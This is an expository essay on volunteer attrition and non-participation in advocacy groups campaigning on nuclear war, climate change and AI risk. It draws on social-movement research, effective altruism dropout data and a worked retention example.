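# Why volunteers drop out of advocacy groups working on distant catastrophic risks

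## What does it mean to drop out of an advocacy group?

Advocacy groups try to change what governments, companies or the public do about a problem. Those that campaign on nuclear war, climate change or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) depend on volunteers, many of whom stop within months or a few years. Social movement researchers know much less about why people leave such groups than about why they join. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2023) describes the literature on exit as "almost non-existent" compared with the literature on joining. Simiti (2024) reviewed the research on exit in *Disengaging from political activism* and found that it had grown quickly since the wave of protest that began in late 2010. However, most of the studies cover a single organization or movement and rely on activists' memories.

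Suppose a physics teacher has believed for years that nuclear weapons should be abolished. She is a sympathizer, someone who agrees with a movement's goal whether or not she does anything for it. She leaves her phone number at a street stall, and an organizer calls, takes her to a meeting and finds her a job on the newsletter. This is onboarding, what a group does with a newcomer between sign-up and regular work. Within months she is a volunteer, a person who gives unpaid time to a group more than once. Making friends there has increased her social embeddedness, the number and strength of her ties to others in the group. She also has a fair amount of efficacy, the belief that the group's action can achieve its aim. Then she has a baby, which reduces her biographical availability, her freedom from work, family and other duties that compete with activism. She starts skipping meetings, then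 stops answering messages, and somebody else takes over the newsletter. Had she kept going, she might have developed burnout, a lasting exhaustion and loss of motivation caused by prolonged strain.

If fifty people join a group one spring and ten are still active two years later, the group's two-year retention rate is 20 percent. A retention rate is the share of people who joined in one period and are still active after a stated time. Attrition is the loss of the other forty, whatever the reason. Those forty may have gone on to do quite different things, and a head count at meetings does not show these differences.

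### Leaving a group and leaving a cause

In *Patterns of Protest*, the sociologist Corrigall-Brown sorts what people do after they first take part into four trajectories. The encyclopedia entry *Disengagement and Social Movements* uses the same four.

| Trajectory | The original group | Activism |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Stays | Continues |
| Transfer | Leaves | Continues in another group |
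| Abeyance | Leaves or goes quiet | Pauses and later resumes |
| Disengagement | Leaves | Ends |

The teacher could fit any of the last three rows. If she finds a disarmament group that meets online after the baby's bedtime, she has transferred. If she comes back when the child starts school, the gap was abeyance. Abeyance differs from disengagement only in that the person later returns, so a researcher who calls her after six months cannot tell which it is, and she may not know herself. A study with a short follow-up will therefore count some people as lost who are only away. A reviewer of *Patterns of Protest* reads Corrigall-Brown as expecting more transfer and abeyance than disengagement. If the same holds for groups concerned with remote dangers, a fair part of their attrition does little or no harm to the wider cause.

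*Thoughts on my relationship to EA* describes a real case of transfer. It is a first-person account by someone who spent a decade as a leader in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, organizing at Harvard and working at the research organization Rethink Priorities. The writer then took up PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, and gave up a job and "all the comforts of a community I loved" to do so. Anyone counting effective altruism's members would record a departure, even though the number of people working to reduce the risk from AI had not fallen.

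Whether a volunteer has transferred or disengaged depends on how the cause is defined. When Bert Klandermans studied the Dutch peace movement in its decline, he called the people who moved on "shifters". According to Simiti, the label covered those who went to other causes as well as other movements. Corrigall-Brown likewise counts people as disengaged only if they leave protest politics altogether. But a teacher who stops campaigning for disarmament and starts campaigning for cheaper housing no longer works on nuclear war, even though she is still an activist. For a group that wants to know whether its cause is losing people, it is more useful to define disengagement as leaving both the group and activism for that cause.

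A group can encourage abeyance. *I am a longtime volunteer with PauseAI/PauseAI US* tells volunteers that "the work will continue to be done while you recover", which amounts to permission to take a break without resigning.

Even membership is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Simiti cites Kathleen Blee's research on racist organizations, in which some interviewees went to meetings but did not consider themselves participants, while others did very little but claimed to be members. People also leave in different ways. Someone who only goes to the occasional demonstration can leave by staying at home, which Klandermans calls passive defection, but someone with a regular role has to take active steps to leave. A few people who leave become public enemies of their old organization. The vast majority go unnoticed, which is one reason researchers know so little about them. Fillieule points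 out in *Disengagement from radical organizations* that former activists are by definition absent when the researcher arrives, and that organizations often keep no membership files that would help to find them.

### What volunteers come for, and what groups provide

One influential explanation of why some volunteers stay and others leave starts with what they wanted when they joined. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, distinguishes three motives for taking part. People with an instrumental motive want a result, such as fewer warheads, and think the group can help bring it about. People with an identity motive want to stand with a group they belong to, such as women, farmers, scientists or the movement itself. People with the third motive, which Klandermans calls ideology but "moral motive" describes more plainly, want to live by their convictions and express them publicly, whatever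 the chance of success. Anger strengthens all three motives and makes people more likely to act on them. A volunteer may have one or more of these motives.

An organization has to offer different things to satisfy instrumental, identity and moral motives. Instrumental volunteers need signs that the group is a political force, such as past victories, powerful allies, large turnouts or a growing membership. Persuading them to take part is hard for a reason that the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965. Averting a war is a collective good, which benefits even people who did nothing, so a purely calculating person leaves the work to others. Olson thought that organizations overcome this problem with selective incentives, benefits that go only to those who take part. Klandermans grants that a T-shirt or a free train ticket may help but argues that Olson's logic explains why people stay at home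 much better than why they turn up. Identity and conviction account for the participation that Olson's logic doesn't explain. Groups appeal to identity by providing friends, marches, songs and sometimes a leader to admire, and it is not uncommon for militants to speak of a second family. They appeal to moral motives by explaining what is wrong and giving people opportunities to object to it.

Klandermans, in *Social Movements and the Dynamics of Collective Action*, combines demand, supply and mobilization in one model. Demand is the motives people bring, supply is what organizations offer, and mobilization connects the two. Applied to leaving, the model predicts that a volunteer stays as long as the group provides what she came for. That can end when the group drops its marches or loses a vote it expected to win, or when the volunteer comes to want something else.

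Groups can also recruit people who want something the group never meant to offer. A PauseAI organizer, writing in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in human extinction than in other AI risks or grievances. When subjects such as data centre construction come up, the organizers try to steer the conversation back to extinction. If the demand-and-supply model is right, people who joined because of data centres should be among the first to leave. However, the organizer's estimate is an impression, and it doesn't cover who leaves.

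In this model, a group whose results are decades away has little to show its instrumental volunteers in the meantime, so they might drift off. But Klandermans includes the identity motive precisely because so many movements reach their goals late or never, and people take part anyway. A distant payoff therefore weakens only one of the three kinds of supply directly, and the other two may be unaffected.

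### From dissatisfaction to exit

In Klandermans's separate model of leaving, which Simiti summarizes, people whose demands are unmet go through a series of steps before they leave.

Dropping out begins with insufficient gratification, when taking part no longer gives the volunteer enough of what she wants from it. Her commitment then declines. Affective commitment is emotional attachment to the group and the people in it, continuance commitment depends on what she would lose by leaving, and normative commitment rests on agreement with what the movement stands for. These three need not decline together, and one can make up for another. The teacher may be bored with the newsletter but stay for a while because she is fond of her co-editor. When overall commitment is low and gratification remains insufficient, the volunteer becomes more inclined to leave, and she may feel this way for months.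 The last step is a critical event that prompts her to go, such as a quarrel, a change of leader, a lost campaign or, in the teacher's case, having a baby.

If this is right, the reasons people give for leaving deserve some suspicion. A volunteer who says "I had a baby" is naming the event, but another volunteer with a baby and stronger commitment might have asked for a smaller job and stayed. A group that records the teacher's reason as "no time" will not learn that the newsletter had bored her since Christmas. The model also implies that organizers' chance to keep a volunteer comes in the months before the event.

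*Sustained protest activism and protest cycles* (Walgrave, 2006) gives some support for the commitment step. It used surveys from five anti-war protests in three countries, at two points in time, and found that sustained activism is associated with continuance and normative commitment. But surveys taken at protests reach people who are still coming, so they are better evidence about staying than about leaving. To check that the steps occur in the order Klandermans gives, researchers would have to follow the same volunteers from sign-up to exit, and Simiti lists the lack of such data among the field's main gaps.

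### Motives that change along the way

The French sociologist Olivier Fillieule makes a more basic objection in a footnote, calling Klandermans's division into three motives "far too simple" because it does not explain where the motives come from or how they coexist as a person's involvement unfolds. People often act on purpose without first weighing the costs and consequences. Fillieule therefore wants researchers to ask how someone came to leave, through a series of small changes, before they ask why. This approach uses the term "activist career", which Simiti explains as covering what disposed a person to activism, the forms their involvement took, and how their commitment rose and fell over a lifetime.

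Viewing the teacher's membership as a career shows how her motives changed. She joined because of the warheads, but a year later she comes mostly for the company. When two friends move away, she finds the meetings tedious, although nothing about the warheads has changed. A questionnaire at sign-up would have recorded an instrumental motive and predicted her exit poorly. Simiti describes the same pattern in a study by Rebecca Klatch, in which activists joined a group because they identified with its politics and left because relationships inside it had turned destructive. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* also links continued commitment to what people experience after joining, and mentions activists who drop out because they are frustrated, bored or scared.

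Taking part can also strengthen people's motives. In *The social psychology of protest*, van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) discuss why activists often persist even when they doubt they will win. One explanation, from John Drury and Stephen Reicher, is that protesting together strengthens people's identification with the group and their sense of power. In another study they describe, Nicole Tausch and Julia Becker surveyed protesters twice and found that both pride after success and anger after failure motivated further action. A simple supply model, in which people leave because defeat makes taking part less gratifying, would not predict the second result. Efficacy, embeddedness and protest go together, but it is often unclear which causes which. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans write that "we simply do not know" whether confident people join groups or groups make people confident.

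Most of Klandermans's account holds if demand can change over time. Fillieule's list of what wears commitment down, which Simiti quotes, consists of exhausted rewards, lost ideological meaning and changed social relations, which are close to the instrumental, moral and identity motives. Fillieule disagrees more sharply about the critical event, arguing that leaving results from a process more than from any one occurrence, and that some activists cannot date their exit at all. Fillieule developed this argument for radical organizations, those prepared to use violence, where leaving can mean losing every friend or being hunted as a traitor. A volunteer in a lawful campaign risks little more than some awkwardness. With so little holding her, she may need no critical event to leave, and a slow fade like the teacher's is probably more common.

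### What makes a catastrophic risk distant

Psychological distance is how far off something feels in time, space, likelihood or relation to oneself. For a Dutch schoolteacher, a flood that may strike another continent in 2090 is distant in all four ways. The dangers that concern catastrophic-risk groups are less clearly distant. Nuclear war could start today, but it feels remote because it almost certainly won't start on any given day. Climate change is already doing damage, but much of the worst is decades away and, for many people in rich countries, far from home. People disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and when it might happen, and many no longer think of the danger as far away.

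The payoff can be distant even when the danger is near. Residents who campaign for a pedestrian crossing can use it once it is built. People who campaign against a catastrophe succeed when it doesn't happen, and they may never find out whether they helped prevent it. They can, however, see intermediate results such as a treaty, a cancelled missile base or a new law. The assumption that volunteers tire of waiting needs to be tested against evidence of how they behave.

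Most of the relevant experience comes from three movements. The anti-nuclear movement has campaigned against testing, building and stationing nuclear weapons, and drew its largest crowds in the early 1980s. The climate movement presses for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Its groups range from old environmental organizations to Extinction Rebellion, which is known for blocking roads. The AI risk movement is the youngest. PauseAI says in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that it is building "an organised constituency that cares about catastrophic AI risks".

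## How many volunteers leave, and how soon?

About a third of American volunteers stop from one year to the next. Only 1.3 percent of volunteers serve with a political party or advocacy group, so this rate may not hold for campaigners. But campaigns on nuclear war, climate change and AI have published very little about how many volunteers they lose. Any estimate for them has to start from volunteering in general and from the few movements that have tried to count the people who leave.

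### From one year to the next

From 2002 to 2015, the US Census Bureau asked roughly 55,000 households about volunteering every September. Half of each year's households had also answered the year before, so researchers could check whether the same people were still volunteering. The Corporation for National and Community Service, the federal agency now known as AmeriCorps, reported that 21.7 million people, more than one in three volunteers, dropped out between 2006 and 2007. The agency had earlier reported that three in ten Baby Boomer volunteers dropped out.

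*A Less Charitable Nation* (Dietz and Grimm, 2019) breaks down the results for the whole period by type of organization. Of those who volunteered for a political party or advocacy group, 75.0 percent volunteered again the following year, compared with 69.7 percent for environmental and animal groups, 69.6 percent for religious organizations and 65.7 percent for hospitals and clinics. One possible reason is that few people take up political work casually, so political volunteers may be keener to begin with. In a given year, only 0.3 percent of people who had not been volunteering started doing political work, compared with 7.7 percent who started volunteering for religious organizations.

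The loss to a single advocacy group is probably well above 25 percent, though the survey can't show by how much. Dietz and Grimm count people as retained if they volunteer the next year for any organization, so someone who leaves a disarmament group and starts helping at her son's school counts as retained. The calculation also leaves out anyone who did not answer in both years. That probably includes many people who moved house, and moving is an obvious reason to leave a local group.

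These figures are also getting old. AmeriCorps (2025) found that over 28 percent of Americans volunteered through an organization in the year to September 2023, up five percentage points from a historic low. It now runs the survey only every two years, so the old one-year comparison is no longer possible. The September 2025 round, scheduled for release in 2026 according to AmeriCorps' *2025 CEV Update* (2025), also came two years after the previous one. An article published by Candid, which provides information about nonprofits, still gives the old figure of 65 percent as the average annual retention rate under "normal" circumstances. A charity manager could easily mistake that for the share of volunteers a typical charity keeps.

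### Following people for longer

Comparing one year with another does not show how long volunteers stay. The psychologists Allen Omoto and Mark Snyder studied 116 AIDS volunteers and tried to predict how long each would serve over two and a half years. Volunteers with stronger motivation or less social support served longer. Generally helpful volunteers were more satisfied and better integrated into the organization, but they did not serve longer.

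Omoto and Snyder treated social support as something volunteers brought with them, which is different from friendships made in the group. Their result on support is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that personal ties keep volunteers involved. AIDS volunteers also often help a particular sick person and can see the good they do, while a campaigner against nuclear war usually cannot. The study is more useful as evidence about who stays than as a way to estimate how many campaign volunteers leave.

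Corrigall-Brown's *Patterns of Protest* covers a much longer stretch of life. It draws on a national panel of high school seniors and their parents who were interviewed in 1965, 1973 and 1982 (Jennings, Markus and Niemi 2007, *Youth-Parent Socialization Panel Study, 1965-1982*). According to Corrigall-Brown, two-thirds of Americans say they have belonged to a social movement, attended a protest or taken part in some other contentious political activity. Far fewer are active at any one time, so most of these people must have stopped, at least for a while. That fits the expectation that activists pause or change groups more often than they quit for good.

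The panel's interviews were eight or nine years apart, though, so they are a poor way to measure when people left. A student who joined an anti-war group in the autumn of 1966 and left by Christmas looks much like one who stayed until 1970, unless she remembers the dates. A group therefore can't use the panel to estimate how many newcomers it will lose in the first few months.

### Dropout among effective altruists

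Effective altruists have tried several times to count the people who leave their movement. Their figures are weak but unusually relevant here, because many effective altruists care about distant risks.

The best-known sample comes from *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* (Savoie, 2018), which lists 38 acquaintances Savoie made during a first year in the movement and records how involved they were after five years. All had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by running a local group or pledging part of their income. Savoie sorted them by how large a place the movement had in their lives, using donations of 50 percent and 10 percent of income as rough labels. Nine of the 16 people in the 50 percent group stayed at that level, as did eight of the 22 in the 10 percent group. The other 21 of the 38, or 55 percent,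 had dropped below their original level. Savoie found this "pretty scary", especially since people tend to drift apart from friends who leave, so the list probably included too many people who stayed.

However, people who slipped a level had not necessarily left. In *More empirical data on value drift*, Todd (2020) points out that most of those who fell from Savoie's 50 percent group had only fallen to the 10 percent group, and that perhaps two of the 16 had left altogether. Todd counted people as having dropped out only if they had stopped engaging with the community and had also stopped doing work that its members consider valuable. Todd also looked at several other samples, including some from the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, and one from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice.

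| Sample | People | Years followed | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism team, 2011 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| Everyone at a 2014 weekend retreat | 69 | 6 | About 10 |
| Speakers at the retreat | 24 | 6 | 1 |
| Staff at the retreat | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| People with the biggest career changes recorded by 80,000 Hours | About 27 | About 2 | 0 |

Todd then estimated how many people leave or reduce their involvement over five years. The estimate is 10 percent for highly engaged people with friends or colleagues in the movement, and 20 percent for the roughly 2,000 most engaged members. It is 30 percent for enthusiasts with few such ties, and 40 percent for people who have pledged to donate but do little else. Todd expects losses to slow, with perhaps half to three-quarters as much loss in years five to ten as in the first five.

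The lower figures are a poor guide to volunteers, because 20 of the 24 speakers were working for effective altruist organizations in 2020 and leaving could have cost them a salary. The other people at the retreat are a better comparison. About 20 percent of them dropped out in six years, though even they had been keen enough to give up a weekend. The samples are also so small that losing one of 24 speakers is compatible with a true dropout rate of 20 percent. Todd's colleagues decided who was "still involved" partly from what they happened to know.

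In larger samples, estimates of how many people stay range from 15 to 74 percent. The periods and groups differ a little, but most of the gap comes from the method. About 1,500 people took the community's survey in 2014, and in 2018 some 885 respondents said they had joined by 2014. Wildeford used comparisons like this in *EA Survey 2018* to estimate that roughly 60 percent of members remain after four or five years. The true figure could be lower, because someone who joined in 2013 but first took the survey in 2018 offsets someone who left in the count. Wildeford also tried matching email addresses. Only 15 percent of the people who gave one in 2015 took the 2018 survey with the same address, though many of the rest may have changed it or skipped the survey. Members of Giving What We Can pledge a tenth of their income. About 5.8 percent of them stopped donating each year, and at that rate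 74 percent would remain after five years.

All of this evidence predates effective altruism's worst crisis, the collapse in November 2022 of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Todd noted in 2020 that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal, and that people might leave in larger numbers when one came. When Rethink Priorities surveyed the community about a year after the collapse, 39 percent of respondents said they had become less engaged over the past year. This figure measures reduced engagement among people still involved enough to respond, and would mostly miss those who had left completely.

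### A worked example

This invented example shows how losses add up. A campaign collects 1,000 sign-ups in January, but only 300 of those people ever attend a first meeting. If a tenth of those still active then leave each month, about 159 remain after six months and 85 after a year (300 × 0.9¹²). The organizer can truthfully report a one-year retention rate of 8.5 percent of sign-ups or 28 percent of first-time attendees. The rate would be higher still if she counted only people who came at least twice.

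Losing 10 percent of volunteers a month is far worse than the national figure of 35 percent a year. That works out at about 3.5 percent a month, and would leave 195 of the 300 after a year.

A constant rate is also unrealistic if, as Todd suspects, people are most likely to leave early. Suppose a quarter of those remaining leave in each of the first three months and 4.3 percent leave each month after that. The group ends the year with 85 people, the same number as if it had lost 10 percent a month. After another year it has about 50, whereas a group that keeps losing 10 percent a month has 24. Two groups with the same one-year retention rate can therefore shrink at quite different rates afterward, and an organizer can't tell which will shrink faster without knowing when people left.

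New people keep arriving, of course. Once a group's size has settled down, it follows a simple rule:

size = people joining per month × average stay in months

A group that steadily loses 10 percent of its volunteers a month keeps them for an average of ten months, and if it gains 30 people a month, its size settles at 300. A group that loses 5 percent a month keeps volunteers for an average of 20 months and needs only 15 newcomers a month to reach the same size. A headcount can hide this difference, since both groups have 300 people. If recruitment stops, the first group shrinks to 159 people after six months and the second to 221.

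Attrition is even harder to see when a group is growing. If the first group doubles its intake to 60 a month, it has about 440 volunteers half a year later, even though people stay no longer than before. A movement can grow quickly during a rush of newcomers while losing most of the people who join. This might happen to a movement concerned with AI after an alarming news story.

### Why the studies mislead

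Researchers can interview people who stayed much more easily than people who left. Jurczyk (2019), in *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, interviewed 18 members of the community and found that most did not report any significant drift in their values, which is roughly what one would expect from current members. *Retention in EA*, which tries to compare effective altruism with other movements, uses a survey of young adults who had once attended Southern Baptist youth ministries. Of those who had been most engaged as teenagers, 92 percent still reported at least moderate involvement. But the researcher had recruited them through church mailing lists and Facebook groups, where people who had left the church were least likely to see the invitation. Todd proposes listing the people first, then trying to reach every one of them five years later.

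Treating a mailing list as a membership roll also causes problems, because hardly anyone writes in to resign. At Giving What We Can, 1.7 percent of members left each year, and another 4.7 percent "went silent", meaning the organization hadn't heard from them for two years. Without those annual check-ins, it would still have counted most of the people it was losing as members. In the worked example, a campaign that counts its list has 1,000 supporters at the end of a year in which its active volunteers fell to 85.

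Dropout figures for the same group of volunteers also depend heavily on what counts as staying. *Retention in EA* reports that 90 percent of volunteers in Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights project in which students faced severe violence, were active in civil rights at some point in the next five years. About twenty years later, 48 percent were active in a social movement and 11 percent were very involved in the antinuclear movement. Reporting errors add to the confusion. *Retention in EA* at first gave the five-year dropout rate for vegetarians as 14 to 26 percent. When a reader objected that this looked too low, the author replied that these were yearly rates, included by mistake. The corrected range is 53 to 77 percent.

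Reasons for leaving are harder to establish than numbers, because most studies ask people to look back. Simiti describes disillusionment as a comparison between a fondly remembered past and a present that the activist views negatively. A former volunteer may therefore recall a friendlier group and higher hopes than she would have described at the time. Other people's explanations are no more reliable. One reader of Savoie's post, who had recently had a baby, complained that fellow effective altruists kept assuming that new parents no longer cared about having a high impact. A survey that relied on such assumptions might record a lack of time as a loss of interest.

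A movement can shrink without many individuals deciding to leave. Simiti points out that organizations dissolve or expel people, campaigns end, and some movements demobilize because they have won. People can also leave without the movement shrinking if newcomers replace them, as in the worked example. Surveys of the people who turn up can be hard to interpret too. Walgrave and colleagues compared demonstrators at the height of the protests against the Iraq war in 2003 with those who marched a year later, when the crowds were much smaller. They had not followed the same people, so if the later crowd had been more radical, they could not have told whether protesters had changed their views or the less radical ones had stayed at home.

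## Why do most people who agree with a cause never volunteer for it?

Retention rates cover only people who have joined a group, and most sympathizers never join. In the early 1980s NATO planned to station 48 nuclear cruise missiles at the Woensdrecht military base in the Netherlands. According to the thesis *Kruisraketten Ongewenst*, 550,000 people marched against the plan in The Hague in 1983. The country had about 14 million inhabitants, so roughly 96 percent did not march, though most of them probably agreed with the marchers.

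In a study published in 1987, Klandermans and Dirk Oegema measured this gap for one large Dutch demonstration against the missiles. *Micromobilization* reports that 74 percent of the people they sampled opposed the missiles, but only 4 percent went to the demonstration.

Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans draw the path to a demonstration as a series of forks, with some people dropping out at each one. A person must sympathize with the cause, receive an appeal to take part, want to take part, and manage to do so. Klandermans calls winning sympathizers "consensus mobilization" and getting them to act "action mobilization."

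Of every 100 people in the Dutch sample, 26 were not sympathizers, 70 agreed but did not march, and four marched. If everyone who marched opposed the missiles, about one sympathizer in 18 took part. If the movement had won over all 26 non-sympathizers and they had marched at the same rate, it would have gained one or two marchers, compared with four from getting one more in every 18 existing sympathizers to march. A poll showing that most people worry about nuclear weapons, the climate or AI therefore gives an organizer little idea of how many volunteers to expect.

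Sympathizers who marched had been in contact with the peace movement, knew other people who meant to go, and were not kept away by illness or work. They also believed that the demonstration would have some effect. It was enough to believe that it would push the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race, even if it did not stop the missiles. This belief depends partly on what people expect others to do. Klandermans points out that someone who expects a small turnout has less reason to go, so expecting a small turnout can lead to one.

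### Where sympathizers drop out

The Dutch percentages show how many sympathizers stayed at home, but not at which step they stopped. The sociologists Walsh and Warland studied this near Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where an accident at a nuclear power plant in March 1979 temporarily drove more than 150,000 people from their homes. Local residents formed an organization to keep the plant shut and monitor the clean-up. Of the residents who agreed with these aims, 13 percent took part in its activities. *Micromobilization* lists the reasons the other 87 percent gave, and these reasons fit fairly well into the steps that Klandermans and Oegema describe.

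| Step | Reasons for not taking part | Share of non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Not reached | Did not know the organization existed (26%); never had an invitation (8%) | 34% |
| Not motivated | Opposed to joining any group (9%); disliked the tactics (6%); felt politically powerless (5%); thought others could do the work (5%); did not think the problem serious (4%); social pressures (2%); found the issue too technical (2%) | 33% |
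| Not able | Family and personal preoccupations (18%); economic pressures (7%) | 25% |
| Other | | 8% |

Of every 100 sympathizers, the organization failed to reach about 30. Another 29 or so did not want to take part, and 7 gave reasons that fit none of the steps. The remaining 35 or so were apparently willing. Of these, 13 took part and 22 felt that family, personal or economic pressures prevented them.

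These answers should be treated with some caution. Each person appears under a single reason, though someone who had never heard of the organization may also have been too busy for it. "Too busy" is also a more comfortable answer to give a researcher than "not interested". Only 5 percent thought that others could do the work, although Olson's theory of free riding suggests nearly everyone would give that reason. Perhaps people don't like to admit to it. But the most common answer, not knowing the organization existed, is hard to explain as an excuse, and it came from people who lived near the plant and agreed with the organization's aims.

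The figures suggest that groups lose roughly similar numbers of people at every step. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) describe three corresponding jobs for organizers: telling people what is happening, where and when; convincing them that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks; and helping those who want to attend overcome any obstacles. Putting up more posters does only the first of these jobs.

*Activists "Online" and "Offline"* (Van Laer, 2010) compared people at nine Belgian demonstrations according to whether they had used the internet to find out about the event. Online channels probably reach more people, but they favor those who already have experience of activism. The study predates much of today's social media, so the bias may be smaller now. Still, a group that announces its meetings to its own followers is mostly telling people it has already reached.

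### Losing the will and never getting round to it

In 1994, Oegema and Klandermans studied people who say they will act and then don't, using a petition to the Dutch government against the same cruise missiles. They asked people whether they intended to sign, asked again several months later, and then found out who had signed. This let them distinguish erosion, in which willing people stop being willing, from nonconversion, in which people stay willing but never act.

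Some months later, 18.2 percent of those who had intended to sign had changed their minds (erosion), and 14.8 percent of the rest still failed to sign (nonconversion). Out of 1,000 people who intended to sign, 182 would be lost to erosion and 121 to nonconversion, leaving 697 who signed.

People in both groups tended to have a weak commitment to the campaign, but their surroundings differed. Erosion was more common among people whose friends and family did not support the campaign, and nonconversion was more common among people who had no contact with others who signed. Suppose the physics teacher has told a pollster that she will sign. If her colleagues think disarmament is naive, she may come round to their view by the spring unless she has other supporters around her. If they agree with her but nobody brings the petition into the staff room, she may still be meaning to sign when the campaign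 ends.

Signing a petition takes a minute, yet three in ten people who were willing to sign did not. More demanding activities lose many more people. Klandermans cites surveys from 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010 in which about a quarter of people had signed a petition in the past year and 6 to 7 percent had been on a lawful demonstration. Volunteering takes far more time than either, so the 1987 and 1994 studies probably underestimate the share of supporters who never volunteer, although people's reasons for not acting may be much the same.

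Even for protests, intending to take part doesn't reliably predict taking part. In *From Correlation to Causation* (2013), van Stekelenburg, Anikina and colleagues describe the correlation between the two as "moderate at best". When people raise their hands to volunteer at a public meeting, organizers should expect rather fewer of them to turn up the following week.

### Who goes through with it

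Van Laer (2017), in *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, collected data on 2,100 people who took part, or might have taken part, in a national climate demonstration in Belgium. Personal networks and motivation both helped to explain who marched, but they played different roles at different stages, which a single ranking of the two would obscure. The petition study supports this. Supportive friends seem to help people keep their intention to act, while contact with people who are acting turns the intention into action.

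The sociologist Doug McAdam made a similar comparison for Freedom Summer, a much more dangerous commitment. He compared the people who went with the "no-shows," students who signed up but did not go. Ninety percent of those who went had already been active in a movement or civic organization, a larger share than among the no-shows. The comparison is useful because both groups had agreed with the cause strongly enough to volunteer.

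The participants also had few competing duties. Only 22 percent had full-time jobs, and most of those were teachers with the summer off. Fewer than 10 percent were married and 2 percent were parents. These figures describe only the people who went, so they don't show that jobs and children kept the others at home. A project that recruits students will have few parents among its participants even if parenthood deters nobody.

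There is better evidence that biographical availability affects how much time people give. Wiltfang and McAdam studied the sanctuary movement, in which American churches sheltered Central American refugees in the 1980s, and found that members with fewer outside duties gave it more time. A full-time job was not always an obstacle, since teachers and other professionals who could arrange their own hours still took part. Clergy were among those who gave the most, because the work fitted their jobs. For a campaign that needs volunteers every week, the number of hours people work may therefore matter less than whether they can choose when to work them.

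### Reluctance to be seen with activists

Some sympathizers know about a group and have time to volunteer, but stay away because they dislike the idea of being activists. In *I Don't Really Want to Be Associated With the Self-Righteous Left Extreme*, Stuart, Thomas and Donaghue (2018) asked 112 Australians to describe in their own words what they thought about joining a group to bring about social change. Fifty-four were university students and 58 came from a database of the wider public. All had taken part in collective action or had wanted to.

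Three reservations came up often among people who agreed with a cause. They disliked what some groups did for it, especially loud protest. They feared being taken for extremists or "professional protesters". They also worried about losing their independence in a group, and with it their ability to do any good. Stuart and colleagues call this deliberate staying away "motivated inaction". A campaign that mistakes it for apathy might respond with more alarming leaflets, which will do little to recruit someone who is already alarmed but dislikes loud protest.

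The study is better evidence of what these reservations are than of how many people they stop from volunteering. The participants were a convenience sample, and they were asked directly about reservations, so most could be expected to name one. At Three Mile Island, only 6 percent of non-participants blamed the organization's tactics and 2 percent blamed social pressures. Adding the 9 percent who were against joining any group brings the total to about one in six. The share may be higher for movements with a more confrontational reputation. *Micromobilization* gives the example of Earth First!, which drives nails into trees to stop loggers from felling them. Many people who oppose logging on public land would not want to do that.

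Stuart and colleagues suggest that groups could offer sympathizers ways to act on their own. Someone who won't march might write to a politician every month. This would get more people to do something for the cause, but it may do less to keep them involved, since a person who writes letters at home makes no friends in the group.

### Does it take a friend?

Organizers often believe that being asked by someone you know matters more than conviction, and a good deal of evidence supports them. Klandermans and Oegema found that friends, relatives and neighbors had more effect on who intended to join one Dutch peace march than contact from a peace organization did. *Micromobilization* also describes interviews with 34 women activists. Only eight had become involved on their own initiative, while friends or acquaintances had recruited 13, husbands or boyfriends 3, and other relatives 10. Many of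 the women said they became involved because their beliefs had changed, but for most of them the change came after they had met people in the movement.

McAdam and Paulsen found that personal ties make people more likely to hear about an event, but that this seems to matter less than what their friends will think of them if they stay at home.

Friends can draw people into protest, but protest can also give people friends. The study by van Stekelenburg and colleagues was unusual in being able to separate the two effects. The researchers surveyed residents of a newly built Dutch neighborhood about a month after they moved in, and again two months later. Between the surveys, the city allowed a mosque to hold services in a community building, and some residents protested. Having a larger social network made residents more likely to join the protest. Since the researchers had asked about people's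 contacts before the dispute began, those contacts could not simply have resulted from it. But this was a dispute over a nearby building, and neighbors may have less influence on whether someone campaigns about a danger that is years away.

Organizers also don't ask people at random. According to Klandermans, they start with people they know and often need to go no further. They presumably also ask the friends they expect to say yes. Some of the apparent effect of an invitation therefore comes from organizers choosing people who were already likely to volunteer.

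Studies that compare only sympathizers also understate how much conviction matters. Everyone in them already agrees with the cause, so their opinions vary too little to explain much of the difference between those who act and those who don't. Even so, in the Dutch petition study, weak commitment was associated with both erosion and nonconversion.

Some people join a movement without being asked. The sociologist Kristin Luker found that most of the pro-choice activists she studied in the United States had been recruited by others, whereas the pro-life activists were more likely to have sought out the movement themselves. A person who believes that abortion is murder may not need a friend's prompting to act. People who believe that an arms race or a new technology could kill everyone might behave similarly, but Luker's finding does not show this, since it concerns a different kind of belief.

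Conviction and personal ties may also depend on each other. Hall's *Availability factors in social movement participation* surveyed 796 members of the Sojourners, a Christian social movement organization, in 1992. It found that social networks mattered most for getting people involved only when people agreed on what was important. A friend's invitation to a disarmament meeting probably has little effect on someone who thinks disarmament is a waste of time.

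Conviction probably matters more for regular volunteering than for marching. A friend's invitation can bring a lukewarm sympathizer to a march, but it is less likely to keep her editing a newsletter for three years. Klandermans describes long-term activists as people who know that others benefit from their work without helping, but who carry on because they care a great deal and think nobody else will do the work if they stop.

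The organizers' belief is about half right. Among people who already agree with a cause, an invitation from someone they know often determines who turns up, and a group can provide one. But it does not replace conviction, and people with enough conviction sometimes turn up without an invitation.

### Do people who join through friends stay longer?

As Stuart and colleagues point out, the classic models of participation cover only the steps up to taking part in a single event. Research in this tradition therefore gives only indirect evidence on whether people who join through friends stay longer than those who join after a news story or a shock such as the accident at Three Mile Island.

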